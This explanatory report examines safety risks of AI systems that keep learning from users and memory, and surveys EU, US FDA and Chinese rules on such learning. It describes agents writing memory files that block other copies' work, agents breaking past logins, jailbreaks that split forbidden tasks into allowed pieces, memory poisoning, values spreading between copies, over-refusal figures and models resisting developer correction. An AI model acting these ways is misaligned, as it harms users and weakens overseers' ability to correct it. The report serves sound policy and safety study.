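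Part of this disagreement is about what should count as harm. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to give a dose for injection but described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many such answers even though they discouraged drug use. A doctor who treats addiction might well see the same answer as an improvement.

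### What a thumbs down leaves out

Honest ratings can do little to show whether a change is wanted or harmful. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model how much of a certain drug a person can take, and it refuses them all. Of these people, 50 mean to harm someone. The refusal annoys 45 of those 50 and 570 of the other 950.

| | People who mean harm | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about the dose | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
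| Disliked the refusal | 45 | 570 | 615 |

Only 45 of the 615 dislikes, or about 7%, come from people who mean harm. That is close to the 5% among everyone who asked, so the developer can learn very little from a dislike about the person who gave it. Because more than 60% of users object, preference tuning would push the model toward answering.

Filtering out hostile users wouldn't change this. If a perfect filter removed all 50 people who mean harm, the share of users who dislike the refusal would fall only from 61.5% to 60% (570 of the remaining 950). Their ratings are honest, and they had good reason to want an answer.

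Whether the model should answer depends on something nobody rated. If an answer brings each honest user a benefit of *b* and each harmful user does damage of *h*, answering does more good than harm only when

950 · *b* > 50 · *h*, or *h* < 19 · *b*.

The damage may be well below that limit for a mild painkiller, but it could be thousands of times above it for a drug that kills in small amounts. The 615 dislikes would be the same in both cases, so the developer has to get an estimate of the damage from another source, such as a toxicologist. The developer could also offer a third kind of answer, which gives the recommended dose and the signs of an overdose but not the amount that kills.

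The same trait can also be useful in one task and dangerous in another. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and stopping it from being lazy when a task gets difficult. The new model was less lazy than earlier ones but did not stay within scope reliably enough. Users are likely to reward an agent that gets past obstacles. An agent should retry a failed download, but if it reaches a login page, trying a password it found in somebody's files would be a break-in. A rating of the finished task would not distinguish the two.

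Chen and colleagues argue that a harmless lesson can also become unsafe once a system stores and reuses it. Proposals for telling wanted changes from harmful ones are therefore also based on which rule the change affects, whom it reaches, who taught it, and whether people can read and undo it.

### Fixed rules and adjustable preferences

One proposal is to let users' feedback change a model's preferences but never the developer's published rules for how it should behave. Users could teach a model to write shorter answers or drop a cheerful tone, but not to write ransomware, however many of them complained about refusals.

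Anthropic's rules on cybersecurity show how wanted changes might be told from harmful ones. They prohibit some requests and treat others as benign, including secure coding and fixing known weaknesses. Between these is a tier of high-risk requests that could serve attack or defence, which Anthropic's filters block for users with general access. Feedback could safely reduce refusals of benign requests and would have no effect on refusals of prohibited ones.

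Developers also change the rules themselves. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 blocked searches for vulnerabilities in source code. With Opus 5, the company began to allow them for everyone, because finding bugs is a normal part of writing secure software. It continued to block such searches in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need them. The drop in refusals alone would not show whether Anthropic had changed its rules or repeated pressure from users had made the model refuse less. But Anthropic had given a reason for the change and measured whether its filters still caught harmful requests, and neither would have happened with gradual drift.

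A rule that judges each request separately also fails when the requests are harmful only in combination. Trajectory Labs, a company that tested Fable 5.1's safeguards, reported 11 possible failures. In ten of them, the testers split a forbidden task into defensive or educational requests that the rules allow. Four of those sessions ended in a working attack, after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. A system that learns from its users faces the same problem when they teach it something harmful in pieces.

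### One account or everyone

Another proposal is to let people change the system more freely for themselves than for others. A novelist who wants blunt criticism can have it in her own account without making the model harsh toward a nervous student. If they shared one model, the developer would have to find a tone that suited both.

Separate settings help much less when the harm falls on someone else. If a man teaches his own assistant to help him track his former wife, the change affects only one account, but she is still in danger. A change to one account can also harm the person who asked for it, as when someone teaches an assistant to encourage them to use drugs again.

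Developers can also make the model stricter for particular accounts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of risky requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This lets OpenAI be more cautious with some people without refusing more harmless requests from everyone, provided it flags the right people. It could flag the wrong ones, since an honest security researcher may look suspicious for the same reasons as an attacker.

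Making a shared model stricter can harm people, just as loosening it can, so it is not enough to require approval only for loosening. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, according to Al Hasan and Biswas. A group that wanted to silence discussion of a minority could report every answer on the subject as offensive, and a model that learned from those reports would refuse even more.

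### Who may teach what

Models already give some people's instructions priority over others'. OpenAI's tests check that a model follows the system message over instructions from the developer, the company that builds a product on the model, and follows the developer's instructions over the user's. This ranking applies to instructions within a conversation, but a similar one could apply to learning, so that what a model learns from someone never carries more authority than that person had.

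Without such a rule, a lesson can gain authority at every step. Chen and colleagues describe how an observation becomes evidence, then an instruction, then a workflow rule, and finally permission to use a tool. For example, an agent reads an email claiming that a firm always pays a certain supplier on the same day. It saves the claim as a fact, later turns it into a rule for handling invoices, and then pays an invoice without asking. Nobody authorised the payment, and the email's sender had no right to set the firm's policy.

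Under the rule, the woman who says she is a licensed security tester would have no authority, on her word alone, to teach a shared model that such claims are true. If she has a licence, the provider could check it and give her account wider access without changing how the model treats unverified users who make the same claim.

Authority does not guarantee good judgement. A shop may be entitled to train its own service agent, yet train it to talk customers out of refunds they are owed. People without authority may also know more than those who have it. A pharmacist with an ordinary account may know that a dose is wrong when the administrator of the hospital's system does not. The system could hold her correction until a qualified person checks it, but the wrong dose would stay in use in the meantime.

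Agents can also teach one another without permission. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) describes what it calls destructive refusals, such as locking people out of their own systems or writing memory files to stop other copies from completing a task. It argues that an agent should only decline and explain, and leave any sanction to the provider. The refusal may have been correct, but the memory file turns one agent's judgement into policy for agents that have not seen the original request. The essay gives no figures for how often this happens.

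### Updates that people can read and limit

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes learning that is bounded and readable from learning that is neither. Learning is bounded if the system can't move arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. It is readable if people can see what the system has learned, as they usually can with notes in plain language. The essay describes both as matters of degree. A memory made of stored activations, for instance, may be hard to read but still correspond to a known piece of text.

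An agent's note such as "ask before deleting files" is an easy case because its owner can read it, approve it and delete it later. A nightly adjustment to a model's shared weights is much harder to check or undo.

But people may not understand a lesson even when they can read it. If the refund agent that Shao and colleagues simulated had written down that refunds earn high ratings, a busy manager might have approved the note without foreseeing that the agent would start giving money away. Text is also easy to copy. The essay points out that an agent that stores everything it learns in files could pass its whole acquired character to another agent without anyone stealing the weights.

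The essay suggests another kind of limit, in which a separate monitor checks answers and the system learns only from those the monitor accepts. Rejected answers would then have no effect on what the system learns. However, the system must not learn from the monitor's verdicts, because that would in effect train it to get past the monitor.

Restricting AI systems to learning that people can read may also make them less capable. Steven Byrnes, whom the essay quotes, argues that inventing new fields of knowledge would require continual changes to the weights, and he doubts that language models could do it even then. If he is right about the weights, developers working on the hardest scientific problems would have a reason to accept learning that nobody can read. The essay adds that competition could push them to release such systems to the public.

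### Could learning change a model's values?

The changes discussed so far have mostly been in behaviour, but some researchers worry that a system could also start pursuing different goals. The continual-learning essay describes three ways this might happen. These are arguments about future systems, and there is little direct evidence for any of them.

An agent might change by learning on the job. Developers choose the data for safety training, but an agent that keeps learning is in effect training to do well at whatever work it receives. The essay compares this to people who become less honest about their time when their pay depends on billable hours. Jobs that take weeks might also reward an agent for planning further ahead and caring more about results. The closest evidence comes from simulations such as the one with the refund agent, which show that rewards at work can change an agent's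 conduct, but not that the agent acquired a lasting goal. The essay expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make such changes harder.

Reflection might also change values. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person might start with many ordinary moral beliefs and end up a utilitarian, who wants only to maximise welfare. The results could be good, such as concern for animals, or terrible, such as a plan to end all suffering by ending all life. An agent might begin to reflect because its goals conflict, because it meets a situation that its instructions don't cover, or because its developer wants it to. The essay quotes Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic hopes that Claude will reach its values through reflection and find them to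 be "ones it genuinely endorses".

One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The essay replies that planning already involves asking whether smaller goals along the way are worthwhile, so the habit of questioning goals would exist anyway. It is unclear whether that habit would extend to an agent's most basic aims, and the essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree with its view. Persistent memory makes the issue more important, because a conclusion that once disappeared at the end of a chat could now shape later sessions.

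Values might also spread between copies through shared memory. Alex Mallen, another researcher the essay cites, argues that this would favour certain values. A copy that wants influence over the future has a reason, which other copies lack, to write memories that make later copies want influence too. Something similar has already happened, but with people's help. Adele Lopez has described chatbot characters that persuaded users to bring them back in new chats and to post prompts that helped others do the same. Shared memory would make human help unnecessary, though nobody seems to have shown a model's goals spreading that way in a working product.

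The three processes could reinforce one another if an agent picked up a bad habit at work, reflected until the habit seemed like a principle, and saved the principle where other agents would read it. The change might look like progress at each stage. To decide whether it was, people would have to compare the new values with their own, and they also disagree with one another about values.

### Resisting attackers without resisting repair

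A model that is hard to corrupt may also be hard to correct. Suppose an attacker needs 250 examples to teach a model something harmful, and the developer needs 200 to undo it. If a new training method makes every example one tenth as effective, the attacker needs 2,500 and the developer 2,000. The change still favours the developer, who has plenty of computing power and doesn't need to hide, while the attacker has to get 2,500 examples past the filters. But the developer's other improvements to the model also need ten times as many examples.

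A defence has to treat the developer's examples differently from the attacker's, but it may not be possible to tell from the examples who sent them. One view is that the model should tell them apart by judging what a lesson would lead it to do. A model can consider the whole conversation and may recognise a harmful lesson that no rule or filter anticipated. In the essay's interpretation, Anthropic's approach rests partly on the belief that values become more robust and generalise better after a model has reflected on them. On this view, a model that understood why it should not help a stalker would be harder to persuade to help one than a model that had only learned to refuse requests containing certain words.

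The best argument against relying on a model to judge what it learns is that learning can change its judgement. A model whose values have already shifted will assess the next lesson by those values, and may see its developer's attempt to correct it as an attack. The therapy model that Williams and colleagues trained nearly always explained its harmful advice as good for the user. A model's judgement can also weaken within a single conversation, without any change to its weights. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It also seemed somewhat more willing than its predecessor to accept a harmful request presented as an academic exercise.

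The opposing view is that authority over updates should lie outside the model. The developer decides which data may change the weights and secures the training system with passwords, approvals and records. User feedback has to pass through filters and limits, some of which an approved repair can bypass. The weights can then stay easy to change, because the developer controls who may change them. This works less well for a system that learns directly from conversation, since messages from the developer arrive in the same form as messages from someone pretending to be the developer.

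The best reply to this view is that a model which accepts every authorised change is only as safe as the people who authorise the changes. They may be careless, malicious or under commercial pressure, and a thief with their passwords could make the same changes. OpenAI, for example, approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update through its normal process. Unlike a fully obedient model, one with some judgement of its own might have resisted learning to flatter people.

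For current systems, the case for outside authority over updates seems stronger, mainly because mistakes are easier to fix. If a developer makes a bad change to a model that accepts correction, the developer can reverse it once someone notices. If a model wrongly blocks a repair, the fault stays, and people lose their ordinary means of fixing it. Under outside authority, the model can still refuse a harmful request in conversation and object to a change without obstructing it. Anthropic asks for something like this in its constitution, which tells Claude that if it disagrees after reflection, "we want to know about it". Such objections could warn a developer who had made an honest mistake, but they would not restrain one who preferred to ignore them unless somebody outside the company could see them too.

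## What do laws and standards ask of systems that keep learning?

Developers largely decide how a general chatbot may learn from its users. The European Union, the United States and China have stricter rules for some narrower products, and those rules show how an outside authority can limit learning.

### Feedback loops and poisoning under EU law

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest product rules for high-risk systems. This category includes AI for sensitive tasks such as recruitment or law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A general chatbot normally falls outside this category.

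The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out two duties that affect learning from users. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its provider must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the EU AI Act calls a feedback loop. Suppose a recruitment tool ranks older applicants too low. Managers then hire few of them, and the tool learns from those decisions to rank them even lower. The provider must design the tool to avoid this and correct the problem if it happens anyway. Flattery spreads through a similar loop, but it is unclear whether a court would call a flattering answer biased.

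The provider must also make the system resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. This requirement is hard to apply to a user who rates answers dishonestly, because the provider has authorised her to rate answers but not to change how the system treats other people. It is also hard to apply to planted memories, because Article 15 names attacks on training data, attacks on pre-trained components and deceptive inputs, but not attacks on stored memory. However, the list is not exhaustive, and a planted memory could count as a deceptive input because it reaches the model as part of its input.

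Under Article 15, providers choose an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions, and the system must perform consistently throughout its life. The article sets no minimum score for accuracy or for resistance to poisoning.

### When does learning create a new system?

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

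According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes to the algorithm and performance of a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. A provider can't know in advance which weights the system will end up with, so in practice it has to describe a range of permitted changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, interprets the recital this way and says that learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series it appeared in.

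CERRE gives the example of a company that regularly retrains a recruitment tool on the past year's applications, which may slightly change how well it works for different groups of people. Whether this requires a new assessment depends partly on what the provider wrote in the first one. A provider therefore has a reason to describe the expected changes broadly. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on when a change requires a new assessment.

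A change can be substantial even if the weights stay the same. In another of CERRE's examples, the company adjusts the tool's scoring through its settings page, which may alter the risks without any new code or training data. A large store of memories could presumably alter them too. CERRE also lists unlearning among the changes that might affect compliance, so a provider that expects to remove poisoned lessons should cover that in its original assessment.

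These high-risk duties did not yet apply in late 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on July 27. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new starting dates as December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

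### What applies to general-purpose models?

The Act sets separate duties for developers of the models behind chatbots. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines Article 55 as the counterpart of Article 15 for these models and finds shortcomings in both. Article 55 covers only models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. These duties could cover harm from user feedback, but Article 55 doesn't mention feedback loops or state how much a model may learn before its developer has to evaluate it again.

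The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific but voluntary. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to update their safety report if further training materially changes a model's capabilities or tendencies, but they have to judge which changes are material.

CERRE points out that a general-purpose system has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to measure later changes against. The stricter rules can still apply to a company that builds on such a system, for example by using a chatbot to make a recruitment tool, which makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. If the developer of the underlying model then replaces it with a newer version, the company has to work out whether its tool still complies, even though it did not make the change.

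It is also unclear how the Act treats a limited release. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE says the status of A/B tests on ordinary users is uncertain. Developers would face a heavy burden if every such test counted as a release, but they could expose many people to an unassessed version if none did.

### A medical device that may learn within limits

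The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed way to approve learning in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, a medical device manufacturer tells the FDA which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), the FDA authorises these changes as part of the first application to sell the device, so the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for each one.

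The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The guidance is advisory, and having a plan is optional. But any change made under a plan without a new application must follow what the FDA authorised.

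For example, the manufacturer of a device that examines retinal photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease might want to retrain it every three months on photographs from the clinics that use it. In its description of the planned retraining, the manufacturer could allow changes that improve how well the device detects this disease, but not changes that add other diseases.

The method allows training only on photographs whose diagnosis two eye specialists have confirmed. The manufacturer tests each new version on 400 diseased eyes and 1,600 healthy ones from clinics that supply no training data. To pass, the device must classify at least 85% of the healthy eyes as healthy. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of diseased eyes it detects must be at least 90%. If a version fails, the clinics keep the previous one.

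The impact assessment compares the benefit of finding more disease with the harm of missed cases and needless referrals. It also covers whether an improvement for most patients might hide worse results for a smaller group, such as people with cataracts.

Suppose the manufacturer later proposes four changes, and both retrained versions clear enough healthy eyes:

| Proposed change | Result | What the manufacturer can do |
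|---|---|---|
| First retraining | Finds 380 of 400 diseased eyes (95%), and the interval starts above 92% | Release it without a new application |
| Second retraining | Finds 368 of 400 (92%), but the interval starts at about 89% | Keep the first retrained version |
| Detecting glaucoma as well | Outside the plan | Apply to the FDA again |
| Learning from clinics' unconfirmed diagnoses | Outside the plan | Apply to the FDA again |

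The second version may well be good enough, but 400 diseased eyes are too few to show it. With a larger test set, the manufacturer could accept more good updates without lowering the standard.

This is the clearest legal limit on learning, because the regulator reviews the permitted changes, the test and the passing score before the device learns anything. The passing score stays fixed, so small losses can't add up from one update to the next. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* reports that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

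The plan does not remove every risk. A dishonest clinic would struggle to get false diagnoses past two specialists, but if it succeeded, the test could miss a backdoor triggered only by a rare mark in the photograph. An approved change can also cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. An update within the plan makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm program was tested with the old estimates and may now work less well.

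### Why a chatbot is harder to fit into such a plan

The retina device does one job, and specialists can check the results for errors. A chatbot may write a poem, correct a contract and give medical advice within the same hour. Its developer can't list everything it might learn from those conversations, and many of them have no correct answer to test against.

A plan that said only that the chatbot may "become more helpful from user feedback" would satisfy the requirement for a description, but it would also have permitted OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. Listing every permitted change would rule out most of the benefits of learning from users.

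A developer could still write a useful plan for one part of a chatbot. The plan might let feedback change the length and tone of answers, as long as the model keeps passing fixed tests for refusals, over-refusal and sycophancy. This would limit the harms the developer knows how to test for, but a change of tone could affect behaviour that none of the tests cover.

### China's rules on companion chatbots

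China's interim measures on human-like AI interaction services directly limit training on some conversations. They came into force on July 15, 2026, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

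Under Article 16 of China's rules on AI companion services, companies "must not use sensitive personal information in interaction data for model training" without separate consent, according to the English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Other laws can create exceptions. Sensitive personal information in Chinese law includes health records, finances and religious beliefs, which people may well discuss with an AI companion.

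The draft was stricter. According to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, it required separate consent for "users' interaction data or sensitive personal information", which would have covered ordinary conversations too. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* called this burdensome, because nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China trained on user data by default and let people opt out.

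Lawyers disagree about how much the final version changes this practice. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) says that data used to train these services needs separate consent and that companies may have to revise their opt-out systems. The text of Article 16 supports a narrower reading, in which only sensitive information requires separate consent. Even under that reading, a companion service would have to separate sensitive conversations from the rest, so it may be easier to ask for consent to use them all.

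Consent protects privacy but does little against poisoning, since an attacker will agree to the use of her conversations. Article 11 separately requires companies to clean and label training data and prevent data poisoning, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures (2026). The article doesn't specify how well the defences must work.

Other provisions address the harm that ordinary feedback can do. Under Article 8, a service may not cater to users so much that it makes them emotionally dependent and damages their real relationships. Article 10 forbids companies from making dependence or psychological control a goal of the service. A company that rewarded its model for every extra minute of conversation might break these rules even if users were happy with the service.

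Companies must carry out a new safety assessment when new technology causes a major change in a service, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The measures don't define a major change, so a series of small updates might never require an assessment on that ground. The maximum fine for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins. The authorities can also order a company to stop the service, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

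### Security advice and developers' own rules

Standards and security guides can give more detailed instructions than these laws, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. *V3. Real Time Learning*, an early draft from the security organisation OWASP, covers models that train continuously on user interactions. It recommends monitoring conversations, looking for attempts to manipulate the model and preparing to take it offline quickly. It also suggests updating the model in increments that a person approves, but at only one of its three levels of strictness. At Cursor's pace of an update every five hours, someone would have to approve almost five a day.

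MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists memory poisoning as AML.T0080. This gives security teams a common name for attacks like the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, but creates no duty to prevent them. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary. It advises organisations to monitor a system after release, collect and evaluate users' input, and plan for changes and recovery from incidents. It sets no limit on how far a model's refusals may decline before its developer has to act.

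Leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which state when they will test a model for dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this testing covers small updates if they make a model unexpectedly more capable by a large amount. That condition could miss the main danger of learning from users, because a model can become much more likely to give harmful answers without becoming more capable.

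Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to define more precisely when a model needed a full assessment. The October 2024 version, since rewritten, called for one after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The six-month limit would eventually have triggered an assessment of gradual changes that didn't reach a capability threshold, but a service that updated every five hours would release more than 860 versions in that time.
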